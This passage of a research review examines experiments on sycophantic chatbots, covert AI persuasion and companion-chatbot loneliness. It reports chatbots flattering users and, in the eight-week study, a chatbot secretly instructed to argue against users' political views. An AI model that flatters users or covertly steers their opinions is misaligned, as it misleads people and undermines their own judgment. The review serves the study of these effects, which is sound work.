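In the first row, the chatbot recommends $600 to one person and $400 to the other. Both infer that the underlying recommendation is $500 and move a fifth of the way there. The gap shrinks by 20%, close to the 21% that the default chatbot produced in the experiment. In the second row, the flattery is stronger than the users expect, and the gap shrinks by 4%, close to the 3% with the more sycophantic version. The last two rows show naive users, who take the advice at face value. Their choices stay where they were or diverge, as the Bayesian accounts of sycophancy predict.

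But the experiment's main results could occur even if users discounted nothing. Two naive users, for example, might expect no flattery and give the advice a weight of 0.4. If the default chatbot adds only $50 of flattery and the more sycophantic one adds $90, the gap again shrinks by $40 and $8. The users' choices converge because even the flattering advice is more moderate than what they would have chosen on their own. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would need to measure how much flattery users expect.

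### Evidence for and against discounting

Conlon and Schwardmann support their explanation with results from frequent AI users, who should be better at recognising flattery because they know chatbots well. The default chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.26 standard deviations among people who used AI at least weekly and by 0.10 among the rest (p = 0.02). This is some reassurance that heavy users are not the most easily led.

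Frequent users' greater convergence is less convincing as evidence of discounting, because they may simply give the advice more weight. They rated the conversations as considerably more useful than other participants did. We can check this with the model, in which making a chatbot more sycophantic changes the gap by an amount that depends on the weight w but not on the flattery users expect. Switching to the more sycophantic version changed the gap by about 0.23 standard deviations among frequent users and 0.06 among the others. Frequent users therefore seem to have responded more to the chatbot, including its flattery, and this alone could explain why they converged more. The comparison is rough, particularly for the 481 less frequent users.

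The warning-label experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues also counts against the idea that users simply discount the flattery they expect. The warnings lowered users' trust in the chatbot without clearly reducing its influence, even though users who are warned should expect more flattery and correct for more of it. Adding that flattering agreement can harm relationships and well-being made no clear difference either.

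Outside the laboratory, people's awareness of flattery varies. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions about ChatGPT. About 9% expressed serious concern about sycophancy, 10% expressed positive feelings about it, and just over 1% described a loss of trust. One user reported that the flattery had left them "deeply convinced" a project would succeed, and that they recognised the problem only later.

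### Information and other explanations

The evidence that the chatbot passed on useful information is stronger than the evidence that users discounted its flattery. On the seven tasks with a correct answer, such as the tax on a given income, the default chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. Choices also converged more in conversations where the chatbot stated more facts, gave more opposing arguments or mentioned a number close to the correct answer.

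These patterns within conversations are only correlations. A person who is already wavering may ask about the other side and so receive more opposing arguments. Conlon and Schwardmann avoided this problem in part of their evidence by sending the standard opening messages to the chatbot themselves and rating its first replies, which no participant could have influenced. Tasks with more supportive first replies showed less convergence.

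Participants also became more confident that they had made the best decision for themselves, including in tasks without a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann treat this as a further sign that the chatbots gave useful information. However, the more sycophantic chatbot mentioned fewer facts than the default one but raised confidence more in those tasks (0.19 against 0.12 standard deviations), so reassurance may explain part of the rise.

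The researchers found little support for several other explanations. Opposing arguments did not seem to influence users more than supporting ones, as they might have if users had found them more novel. They were also no more effective when the chatbot surrounded them with supporting arguments, as one would expect if flattery made criticism easier to accept.

Extra time to think is harder to rule out. The control group decided right after stating a leaning, while everyone else had about three more minutes. A passing impulse could affect both the leaning and an immediate decision but fade during a conversation. Choices would then converge even if the chatbot's advice had no effect. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that longer conversations did not produce more convergence. But most conversations lasted close to three minutes, so this comparison is weak evidence about how three minutes differs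 from none.

If three minutes of quiet thought would have narrowed the gap just as much, the default chatbot only gave people time to think, and the more sycophantic one amplified their leanings by comparison. A control group that spent three minutes on something else, like the people who talked about pets in the political experiments, would have settled this. The gain in accuracy suggests that the conversations did more than give people time, but that evidence applies only to tasks with a correct answer.

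### Models on the market and what users want

To check whether the chatbot in their experiment was unusually restrained, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the sixty opening messages, two for each task, to 102 other models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Every model gave more supporting than opposing arguments on average. About three quarters were less sycophantic than the experiment's default chatbot, and all were less sycophantic than the deliberately flattering version. They found no upward trend in sycophancy since 2024.

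This comparison covers first replies from models that had no information about the user beyond one message. A chatbot that remembers past conversations could be more sycophantic than the same model was here, given what Bhattacharjee and colleagues found about user profiles.

Participants did not prefer the more sycophantic chatbot. They rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though this difference was only marginally significant. These differences are tiny, but they give a company no reason to make its chatbot more flattering.

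This need not contradict Cheng and colleagues' finding that participants preferred an approving chatbot, because the alternative was a disapproving one. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 Americans discuss three policy questions with a default version of GPT-5.4-mini, one of two more sycophantic versions, or a version told to put accuracy ahead of agreement. Users did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly above the default, but they rated the accuracy-first version below it, at 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction compared with 4.41. Market pressure may therefore do little to increase sycophancy but still discourage companies from reducing it. Naveed and Fain could not tell whether people disliked the disagreement itself or the way the chatbot expressed it.

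Amplification could still be common in everyday life if people mainly sought advice on decisions where a chatbot reinforces their existing leanings. Before each decision except the last, Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants whether they would rather talk to a chatbot about this task or a later one. The default chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.20 standard deviations in both cases. People wanted advice more often on complex tasks and those with a correct answer, and less often on moral ones.

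### How far the results reach

The experiment measured leanings formed about a minute earlier, on problems that most people had never seen. Some of these leanings reflect lasting dispositions, such as generosity or caution with money, but people are unlikely to have spent years defending a view on how to split a shared fund. Using the same set of tasks, Enke and colleagues found that people who were unsure of their best choice responded less to the facts of the problem. A chatbot that explains those facts may therefore influence people more in these tasks than on questions they have already thought through.

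The tasks had little to do with people's identity. An earlier version of *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* called the convergence "depolarization", but the task about a proposed law described the law as bipartisan. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may have stronger effects where identity is involved.

Naveed and Fain's results on policy opinions give some reason for caution. People moved away from the neutral point of the scale in 28% of discussions with the default chatbot and changed their rating in some other way in only about 9%. With the accuracy-first version, they moved away from neutral in 19% of discussions. There was no group that did not chat, so these figures cannot establish how much the default chatbot contributed, but the figures do not resemble the pattern in the thirty decisions.

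Advice may affect real-money decisions differently when they concern a familiar cause. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment in which 572 people decided how much of a possible £97 prize to give to a malaria charity. Neither ChatGPT nor a human adviser changed their behaviour. Because the control group did not state an initial preference, the experiment cannot directly show whether advice moved generous and less generous people closer together.

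The conversations were also short, with about nine messages, and the chatbot had no memory of earlier tasks. Users had no relationship with it and no time to build one, so a slow spiral of the kind Slater described could not have developed.

The researchers' opening message may matter just as much. It told the chatbot which way the user leaned, which gave it a chance to flatter, but it also described the problem fairly. In everyday use, people write their own descriptions, and Sharma and colleagues found that they often word their questions to suit their views. Someone who asks about a quarrel with a sister may leave out the sister's side, and the chatbot then has much less information to help it moderate the user's view.

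## Three weeks and eight weeks of use in two randomised experiments

The experiments on quarrels, politics and money each used a single session, but regular users return to a chatbot for months. Some researchers questioned people again weeks later, but none had them keep talking to the chatbot in the meantime. A shift too small to notice after one conversation could build up with repetition or fade before the next one. Two experiments from 2026 had people use a chatbot over several weeks. In one, the chatbot agreed with people about their personal lives for three weeks. In the other, it quietly argued against participants' views of a political proposal for eight weeks.

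### Three weeks of personal advice

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. The chatbot users held 12 conversations over three weeks, choosing each topic from a list of 16. The researchers focused the list on potentially unwise actions, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep, because uncritical agreement could do harm in these cases.

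All three chatbots ran on GPT-4o. The researchers made the neutral one by having the model write an ordinary reply and then remove any validating language, so it was less approving than a default chatbot would have been. It is still a better comparison than the disapproving chatbot in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, because it took neither side.

| Outcome | Sycophantic compared with neutral chatbot (SD) | Statistically significant? |
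|---|---|---|
| Preference for the chatbot over close friends and family as an adviser | +0.19 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with real-life social contact | −0.20 | Yes |
| Rating oneself above specific people in one's life | +0.11 | No (p = 0.08) |
| Rating oneself above the average person | +0.06 | No |
| Intellectual humility | +0.01 | No |
| Feeling understood by other people | −0.08 | No |
| Time spent with other people | −0.03 | No |

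Of the things people rated after every conversation, only the feeling that the chatbot understood them grew over the three weeks. This feeling started higher and rose faster with the sycophantic chatbot, but it also rose with the neutral one. People's certainty about their own perspective stayed flat or declined slightly. Users of the sycophantic chatbot were more certain than users of the challenging one, but not reliably more certain than users of the neutral one.

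Certainty is the closest of these measures to amplification, and the result suggests that frequent agreement does not make people surer of themselves in general. It is weaker evidence about any particular belief, because people chose a new topic for each session and few of them can have heard the chatbot support the same decision many times. Nobody in the experiment discussed one quarrel with a chatbot every evening for three weeks, so the result may not apply to someone who does.

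Rathje and colleagues found that people were more inclined to see themselves as better than average just after talking to an agreeing chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues found a difference in self-ratings of only 0.06 standard deviations after three weeks, although their data are compatible with an effect of up to about 0.16. This is consistent with the earlier effect being a passing mood, but the comparison also differed, since Rathje and colleagues' control group had talked about pets.

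Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a one-conversation experiment with 1,099 people on personal conflicts. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the sycophantic one did not lead people to blame the other person more or consider that person's point of view less. This makes it more likely that disapproval caused much of the difference in effects between Cheng and colleagues' approving and disapproving chatbots, although the two teams measured different things.

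### Satisfaction with other people

Users of the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral one, although both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. The researchers had planned this measure in advance but labelled it exploratory, and the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it heavily.

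Their explanation is that the sycophantic chatbot raises the standard by which people judge their friends and family. People who used the neutral chatbot felt less understood by it than by the people in their lives, by an average of 0.56 points. With the sycophantic chatbot, the gap was only 0.13 points. In a statistical model, the narrower gap accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction.

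That analysis is weaker than the experiment around it because the researchers could not randomly assign how understood people felt, as they did with the chatbots. The gap also includes people's ratings of how well others understand them, which overlap with their satisfaction with those others. If a friend lets someone down during the study, both ratings will probably fall, whatever the chatbot does.

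One of the team's shorter experiments gives more direct support. After one conversation about a personal problem, 592 people rated how they expected discussing it with a chosen confidant to go. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make themselves understood (d = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26). These responses could matter for amplification even if nobody's beliefs have changed yet, because friends and relatives are the people most likely to contradict a chatbot. In Valkenburg and Peter's model, and in Slater's, such outside influences limit how far media can move a person.

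The three-week comparison does not establish whether the sycophantic chatbot lowered satisfaction or the neutral one raised it. A comparison with the people who had no chatbot could have settled this, but they took only the first and last surveys, and the published comparison is between the two chatbots. Lower satisfaction is not amplification in itself, but it would be if people who were already dissatisfied with their friends became more so while contented people did not.

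Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether some users reacted more strongly than others. People with weak social ties, agreeable personalities or high initial trust in AI advice responded much like everyone else on the study's main outcomes. Valkenburg and Peter's model predicts larger differences between users than this. However, the test was not very demanding, because only one of the four main outcomes changed at all, and satisfaction was not one of the four.

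The sycophantic version did affect people's preference for the chatbot as an adviser. On a seven-point scale, the gap between how inclined they were to ask the chatbot and how inclined they were to ask close friends or family was 0.37 points smaller with that version. This difference appeared early and persisted without clearly growing, which resembles the levelling off that Slater expected in most people. But the study fixed the number of conversations at 12, so it could not test whether people who had come to prefer the chatbot would have used it more, as a spiral requires.

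### Repetition and memory

The chatbots in the three-week study kept no memory between sessions. Jain and colleagues found with several models that memory can make a chatbot more agreeable, so the study may understate how a sycophantic chatbot with memory affects regular users.

Feeling close to a chatbot does not seem to depend on its memory of earlier conversations. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. The chatbot received summaries of earlier conversations for one group, a profile based on a questionnaire for another, and no personal information for the third. People in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot each day. Neither the summaries nor the profile made a detectable difference to closeness, although people clearly noticed the personalisation.

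Akbulut and colleagues also report that, over the five days, people became less comfortable asking other humans for advice, except in the group with questionnaire profiles. Nobody had instructed these chatbots to be sycophantic, so repeated use of an ordinary helpful chatbot might change how people feel about human advisers too. However, every participant used a chatbot, so there is no group of non-users to compare the decline with.

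A longer study found the opposite trend in feeling understood. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to a version of Llama 3.1 for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it act warmer and more eager for a relationship, or colder and more formal. People's sense of connection and of being understood fell by 1.7 points a week on a 100-point scale, and faster with the warmer versions. Yet each week people became sadder about their conversations ending.

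It is unclear why feeling understood rose in one study and fell in the other. The measures differed, since Kirk and colleagues combined feeling understood with feeling connected. They also varied the chatbot's warmth, while Ibrahim and colleagues varied its agreement, and a chatbot can be warm and still tell someone they are wrong. So far, the increase in feeling understood has been found with only one model and one kind of conversation.

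### Which chatbot people choose

Ibrahim and colleagues ran a further experiment with 500 people who had not taken part in the three-week study. Each person described a problem and then had a brief conversation with each of the three chatbots, unlabelled and in random order. When asked which one they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the third or so expected if all three were equally appealing. The published test statistic implies that the other two received about 25% and 20%.

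People who chose the sycophantic chatbot were more likely than the others to explain their choice by saying that it had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it had given the most useful advice. Those who preferred the challenging chatbot more often called its advice objective. Many people evidently preferred agreement even though they recognised that it was different from good advice.

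An experiment by the psychologists Braden Hall and William Hart adds a default chatbot to the comparison. According to Lee (2026), in the Korean article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It is people who choose AI that agrees"), 438 participants each discussed a relationship problem with a validating, challenging or default chatbot. Those with the validating chatbot enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those with the challenging one felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more developed replies. Participants enjoyed the default chatbot about as much as the validating one and engaged with the problem about as deeply.

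Lee gives no effect sizes, so the experiment is useful mainly for its ranking of the chatbots. Hall and Hart also did not measure whether people made better decisions, which is different from whether they felt they had learned something.

These preferences can be consistent with Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that extra sycophancy slightly lowered demand, because Ibrahim and colleagues did not offer a default version. Hall and Hart's participants reacted similarly to the default and validating chatbots, so a default chatbot may already give people about as much approval as they want.

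The subject probably also matters. A person with a relationship problem may be looking for comfort, while someone dividing $1,000 between savings and shares mostly wants to get the answer right. No experiment has offered the same people default and extra-sycophantic chatbots for both kinds of question.

Kirk and colleagues similarly found that moderately warm versions of their chatbot were the most popular, and that the warmest version was less appealing. Warm versions started 11 points ahead of cold ones on a 100-point scale of how engaging they were, but the lead had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth conversation, as people tired of the warm versions and grew to like the cold ones.

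A preference for agreement may last longer. In the three-week study, people continued to rate the sycophantic chatbot as more helpful and understanding than the others. But those 500 people made their choice after a few minutes, which cannot show which chatbot they would still be using months later.

### Eight weeks of arguments in passing

The longest experiment on political opinion tested a chatbot that opposed its users' views. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) examined how much a company could shift opinion by secretly instructing its chatbot to take a side. They chose the topic of universal basic income, which means regular, unconditional payments to everyone, because few Americans have firm views on it and it can come up naturally in conversations about jobs or money.

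The researchers built their own chatbot service, with web search, voice input and most of the other features of a commercial one. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 by default and on Claude Sonnet 5 if the user preferred. Participants were registered voters, mostly from California and Florida. They could bring along a summary of their preferences from the chatbot they normally used, so that the new one would be familiar with them from the start. After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups:

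- For 1,422 people, the chatbot received a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of basic income. It could do so at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where the subject fitted.
- Another 1,106 people continued with the unmodified chatbot.
- The remaining 632 also continued with the unmodified chatbot, but at the end they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

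Participants received $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations. Even so, basic income rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered the topic. The researchers then added an economic news story and a set of economic questions to everyone's home screen, which raised the figure to 60% by the end. On average, the chatbot mentioned basic income in about 2 of a person's 65 conversations and clearly argued the assigned side in only 1.2.

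Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations towards the chatbot's side, with a 95% interval from roughly zero to 0.069. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations. If the proposal for $1,500 a month had been on a ballot, the first shift would correspond to about 1 percentage point of the vote, which is not distinguishable from zero, and the second to about 21 points.

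### Why the covert effect was so small

Most people never heard the covert arguments, but further estimates by Velez and colleagues show that this accounts for only part of the tenfold difference.

| Estimate | Shift towards the chatbot's side (SD) |
|---|---|
| One open conversation, measured immediately | 0.36 |
| Covert arguments, people who heard them and had a suitable conversation in the last 24 hours | 0.14 |
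| Covert arguments, everyone who heard them | 0.068 |
| Covert arguments, the whole group | 0.034 |

About half of the covert group heard the chatbot argue its assigned side at least once. If the arguments affected only these people, the effect on them was twice the group average, or 0.068. That is still only a fifth of the effect of one open conversation.

Forgetting may explain another part. The estimated effect on those who heard the argument was 0.14 among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the topic within a day of the final survey. This estimate is less reliable because these people used the chatbot differently from the rest, and the researchers chose the comparison after seeing the data. If it is accurate, the effect halves again between a recent mention and an average one.

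A recent passing mention and an open conversation still differ by a factor of about two and a half. The open conversation contained more argument, with 212 words in sentences that mentioned basic income in a typical conversation, compared with 54 in a covert one. People in the open conversation also had to think about the subject for several minutes and could raise objections, which the chatbot then answered.

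Before the main experiment, a trial run on another subject showed that a hidden instruction can change opinions when people actually discuss the topic. The researchers paid participants to talk to the chatbot about social media. Some people's chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health, while other people's gave a balanced account. The slanted version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations relative to the balanced one.

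### Whether effects on belief add up

The covert effect did not grow detectably over the eight weeks. Weekly estimates ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 standard deviations, with no upward trend. But this is weak evidence about whether repetition strengthens the effect, because most people heard nothing about basic income in the first five weeks. By the end of week five, even a lasting effect of 0.068 standard deviations on those who had heard an argument would have raised the group average by only about 0.02, too little to detect in a single weekly survey.

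Velez and colleagues also compared people who were likely to hear more about basic income from the chatbot with people who were likely to hear less. They replayed each person's earlier conversations with the hidden instruction switched on and counted how often the chatbot would have brought up basic income. The third of people with the highest counts later had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the lowest counts, but the high-count group's opinions did not move more.

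This is better evidence than the weekly surveys, because the experiment cannot have caused people's earlier habits, but it is still not strong evidence against accumulation. If every persuasive conversation added the same amount, each would add about 0.03, since an average of 1.2 conversations produced a shift of 0.034. A person with one standard deviation more openings would then have shifted by only about 0.01 more. The experiment's 95% interval for that difference runs from −0.045 to 0.038, which is consistent with both steady accumulation and none.

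The social media trial gives a better idea of how the effect changes over time. The researchers removed the hidden instruction after about a week but kept asking participants about social media. The effect fell from 0.17 standard deviations to 0.10 after three weeks and stayed between 0.06 and 0.08 in most later surveys. After nine weeks it was 0.03 and no longer distinguishable from zero.

Because the effect fades, it matters how often people have these conversations. Between the first two of these measurements, the effect shrank by about a sixth per week. If it always did so, and if every new conversation added as much as the first, one conversation a week would eventually produce a shift about six times as large as a single conversation does. One conversation every eight weeks would produce a shift only about 1.3 times as large, because most of the effect would fade between conversations.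 Later conversations would probably add less than the first, since people would soon have heard the main arguments. Still, the calculation suggests that if political effects build up at all, they will build up in the few people who discuss the same subject with a chatbot every week.

### What an opposing chatbot can show about amplification

The chatbot that argued against each person's existing view produced convergence, as expected. People who had opposed basic income moved 0.057 standard deviations towards it, and supporters moved 0.022 away from it. This narrowed the gap between the two groups by about 0.08, so amplification, calculated as half the change in the gap, was −0.04. After the open conversation, opponents had moved 0.22 towards basic income and supporters 0.42 away from it, which narrowed the gap by 0.64 and gave an amplification of −0.32.

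The experiment did not test agreement, but it can suggest a rough limit for one kind of amplification, in which a chatbot occasionally agrees with a user about a political issue during conversations on other topics. In the single-conversation experiments, agreeing chatbots moved people's views about as much as disagreeing ones, or less. If that also holds for passing remarks, eight weeks of occasional agreement would probably shift opinions by less than 0.07 standard deviations. Velez and colleagues expect even smaller effects on more polarised issues.

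The covert chatbot could make only occasional remarks of up to two sentences, when it found an opening. A sycophantic chatbot, however, usually responds to a view that the user has just expressed. It can do so at greater length, and users may ask for more. Sharma and colleagues' participants seemed to follow up far more on answers they agreed with than on those they disagreed with.

People are also less likely to object when a chatbot agrees with them. Those in the covert group rated their chatbot as slightly more biased and slightly more intent on persuading them, by 0.12 and 0.13 standard deviations, and were 0.11 standard deviations less willing to keep using it. Users of agreeing chatbots in the earlier experiments saw little or no bias. A company that secretly opposed its users' opinions would risk losing some users, but that commercial pressure would do little to stop it from agreeing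 with them.

Stated willingness to continue is an imperfect guide to behaviour, though. The covert group had a lower opinion of the chatbot but did not send significantly fewer messages during the eight weeks. They may have continued because they were paid.

How much political agreement a user receives also depends on how often they bring up politics. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis of American conversations with Claude from late September 2026, a few weeks before the midterm elections. About 0.5% concerned elections or voting, and about 5.8% touched on politics, public policy or social issues in any way. Most people therefore give chatbots few opportunities to amplify their political views. The minority who do discuss politics give them many more, but Velez and colleagues suspect that these users are also the most politically engaged, and such people tend to be the hardest to influence.

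No published trial seems to have had a chatbot support people's political views over several weeks. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* followed people for up to 21 days after a single conversation. Kirk and colleagues came closer by assigning some of their participants to discuss British policy debates with a chatbot every weekday for a month, but they varied how warm the chatbot was, not whether it agreed with them.

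Their study did find one belief that seemed to require repeated conversations. After a month, people who had used the warmer versions believed more strongly that AI systems really are conscious than people who had used the colder ones, by about 5 points on a 100-point scale. In a separate experiment, 1,506 people had just one conversation and answered the same questions a month later, and the chatbot's warmth made no detectable difference. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the belief develops through repeated interaction. But one conversation might be enough, with an effect that fades within a month, since the daily users had talked to the chatbot much more recently. Questioning some of the single-conversation group on the day they used the chatbot would have distinguished the two explanations. In either case, the warm chatbot persuaded people in general towards one belief, and the comparison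 does not show whether those who already suspected that AI was conscious moved furthest.

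## Companion chatbots, loneliness and the users most affected

Of users' dispositions, loneliness seems the most likely to enter a reinforcing spiral. A lonely person has an obvious reason to talk to a chatbot, but doing so could replace time with other people and leave that person lonelier. Some people use general assistants such as ChatGPT for company. Others use companion chatbots such as Replika, which companies market as friends or partners, or talk to invented characters on Character.AI.

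A spiral of this kind would count as amplification if the chatbot caused the added loneliness and affected lonely people more than others.

### Following the same people for a year

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) examined whether social chatbot use predicts loneliness and whether loneliness predicts social chatbot use among 2,149 adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia. Participants answered up to four surveys over 12 months, and 979 completed all four. According to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026), each survey asked how often people had used chatbots for social purposes in the past four months, including asking for advice on life decisions as well as seeking company. In each survey, 26% to 30% of participants reported such use.

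Testing Slater's loop requires comparing each person with themselves over time, which a panel study makes possible by surveying the same people repeatedly. Suppose Maria usually rates her loneliness at 6 out of 10 and talks to a chatbot four times a week, while Tom rates his at 2 and talks to one once a week. A lasting trait such as shyness might make Maria both lonelier than Tom and more interested in chatbots. With several surveys, researchers can subtract each person's average from their answers. If Maria has six conversations a week in one period, two more than usual, they check whether her loneliness rises above 6 in the next period. Shyness cannot explain such a rise if she was equally shy throughout.

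A simple model of this kind has two equations. Write l for how far a person's loneliness is from its usual level, and u for the same distance in chatbot use. At the next survey,

new l = a·l + b·u, and new u = c·l + d·u.

The numbers a and d describe how long an unusual spell of loneliness or chatbot use lasts. If c is positive, loneliness leads to more chatbot use, and if b is positive, chatbot use leads to more loneliness. A reinforcing spiral requires both b and c to be positive.

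Folk and Dunn measured loneliness in two ways, which gave different answers about b.

| Link from one survey to the next | One question about emotional isolation | Broader measure of social connection |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling lonelier, then using chatbots more | Found | Found |
| Using chatbots more, then feeling lonelier | Found | Not significant |

Even when both links are positive, the spiral may add very little loneliness. Suppose a and d are 0.3, b and c are 0.1, and a bad spell leaves someone 1 point lonelier than usual. Four months later, the person is still 0.3 points lonelier than usual, and their chatbot use is 0.1 above normal. After eight months, they are 0.10 points lonelier than usual, compared with 0.09 if chatbot use had no effect on loneliness. In this model, deviations keep growing only if b × c (0.01 here) is larger than (1 − a)(1 − d) (0.49 here).

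Average social use of chatbots did not change significantly over the year. This is evidence against a runaway spiral in most users, although the average could hide one in a small minority.

### Why the two measures disagree

Dunn's explanation is that social connection is the more stable of the two. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, she argues that chatbot use would not reshape a person's whole self-image and that its effects should appear first in feelings of isolation. Researchers also have little change to predict when a measure hardly varies within a person.

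Measurement error could produce the same pattern without any effect of chatbots. A single question measures loneliness only roughly, so two people who both answer 5 might really be at 4 and 6. The second will probably use a chatbot more because she is lonelier, and she will probably still be lonelier at the next survey because such feelings persist. Chatbot use will then predict later loneliness even though it caused none of it. A measure with more questions reduces this error, so the false link would shrink or disappear, as it did with the broader measure. Researchers can correct for such error, but this is difficult with only one question per survey.

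Comparing people with themselves also does not rule out causes that change over time. Folk and Dunn asked about major life events such as moving house, breakups, new relationships and becoming a parent. A breakup tended to reduce social connection four months later, but none of the events led to more chatbot use, so they are unlikely to explain the results. Slowly developing depression would be harder to rule out. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution.

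The same difficulty affects a study of Reddit posts by Replika users. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* calls it one of the first causal, long-term studies of AI companions at scale. The users' posts came to contain more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of comparison groups. However, the researchers interviewed 18 users of AI companions, who often said they had turned to one during loneliness, grief or a relationship breakdown. If the comparison users were not going through anything similar, the Replika users' posts might have changed in the same way without the chatbot.

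### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Randomised trials avoid this problem, as long as researchers compare the groups they assigned. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days and analysed the results of 981 participants. They randomly assigned each person a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or freely chosen) and a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice). Loneliness fell slightly during the month, but the trial had no group of non-users, so it is unclear whether ChatGPT contributed. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the change of season as possible causes.

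In the first version of their paper, from March 2025, Fang and colleagues reported that people assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than people who chose their own, and that people assigned to voice ended up slightly less lonely than those assigned to text. These comparisons adjusted for how long people used the chatbot, which is a mistake if the assignment changes how long they use it. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day and users of the expressive voice 6.16. At six minutes a day, the adjustment therefore compares unusually keen text users with typical voice users, which brings back the differences between people that randomisation had removed. In a later version, they report no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

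The clearest associations were with daily time spent using ChatGPT, which ranged from 1 minute to almost 28. Heavier users ended the month lonelier, spent less time with other people and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, even after adjustment for their starting levels. Participants chose how long to use it, so these results are correlations even though the trial was randomised. Someone whose month was going badly may have talked to ChatGPT longer for that reason.

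*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion report on the same trial, also found that people's initial emotional state predicted their final one. This does not by itself show amplification. Fang and colleagues' coefficient for loneliness is 0.88, so a person who began one point lonelier than another ended about 0.88 points lonelier. The gap between lonely and less lonely people therefore narrowed slightly, which regression to the mean alone would produce. Detecting amplification would require showing that the gap narrowed less among chatbot users than among people without a chatbot.

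### A shift in whom people want to talk to

The assigned topics changed people's preferences. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers that the same 981 people gave before and after the month. Participants said whether they would choose an AI to talk to about personal issues and whether they would choose a human, and they could choose both.

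| Assigned conversations | Would choose an AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6%, 43.2% | 82.6%, 72.3% |
| Freely chosen | 24.9%, 34.4% | 80.5%, 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2%, 19.0% | 83.1%, 81.6% |

Compared with non-personal conversations, both other kinds significantly increased willingness to choose an AI, but only the personal conversations significantly reduced willingness to choose a human.

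The groups already differed before the trial, when 31.6% of the personal group would have chosen an AI, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group. If the groups were about equal in size, random assignment would produce a difference this large only about once in a thousand trials. Dropout may explain it. More than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled withdrew or did not meet the inclusion criteria, for instance because they missed too many daily tasks. People who disliked discussing their private lives with a chatbot may have been more likely to leave the personal group. Shi and colleagues adjusted for initial preferences, but those who stayed may also have been easier to win over.

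Two shorter experiments in the same paper tested whether the shift depends on what people wanted at the start. Participants chose whether to share a recent emotional experience with an AI or with a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other for five minutes, regardless of their choice. Among the 944 people in the final analysis, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI wanted an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person.

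The effect was about as strong among people who had first asked for a human (a coefficient of 0.61) as among those who had asked for an AI (0.70). The conversation therefore persuaded both groups towards AI, whereas amplification would have pushed them apart. A spiral is still possible, because the result suggests that using a chatbot for support makes people want to use it again, even if they had not wanted it at first. But these are stated preferences for an AI over a stranger, and the same people may not prefer an AI to a friend.

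### Three weeks with Replika

Guingrich and Graziano's *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) had a control group, which the ChatGPT trial lacked. They randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least 10 minutes a day either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 people who completed the trial, the two groups did not differ significantly after 21 days in loneliness or social health, a measure that includes satisfaction with friends and family.

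With 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, the trial can rule out only large effects. It had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.45 standard deviations, but only about a 25% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2.

Replika users reported a stronger wish for company or support after one week (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale) and after two, but not after three. Guingrich and Graziano interpret this as a greater desire to connect with other people, but the questions were not specifically about people. A user who said they wanted to talk to someone right now might have been thinking of Replika.

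Four weeks after the trial, 22% of those in the Replika group who answered a follow-up survey said they had kept using the app, compared with 62% of the word-game group. However, a spiral would be hard to detect in a random sample of paid participants, because most of them would never have installed a companion app on their own.

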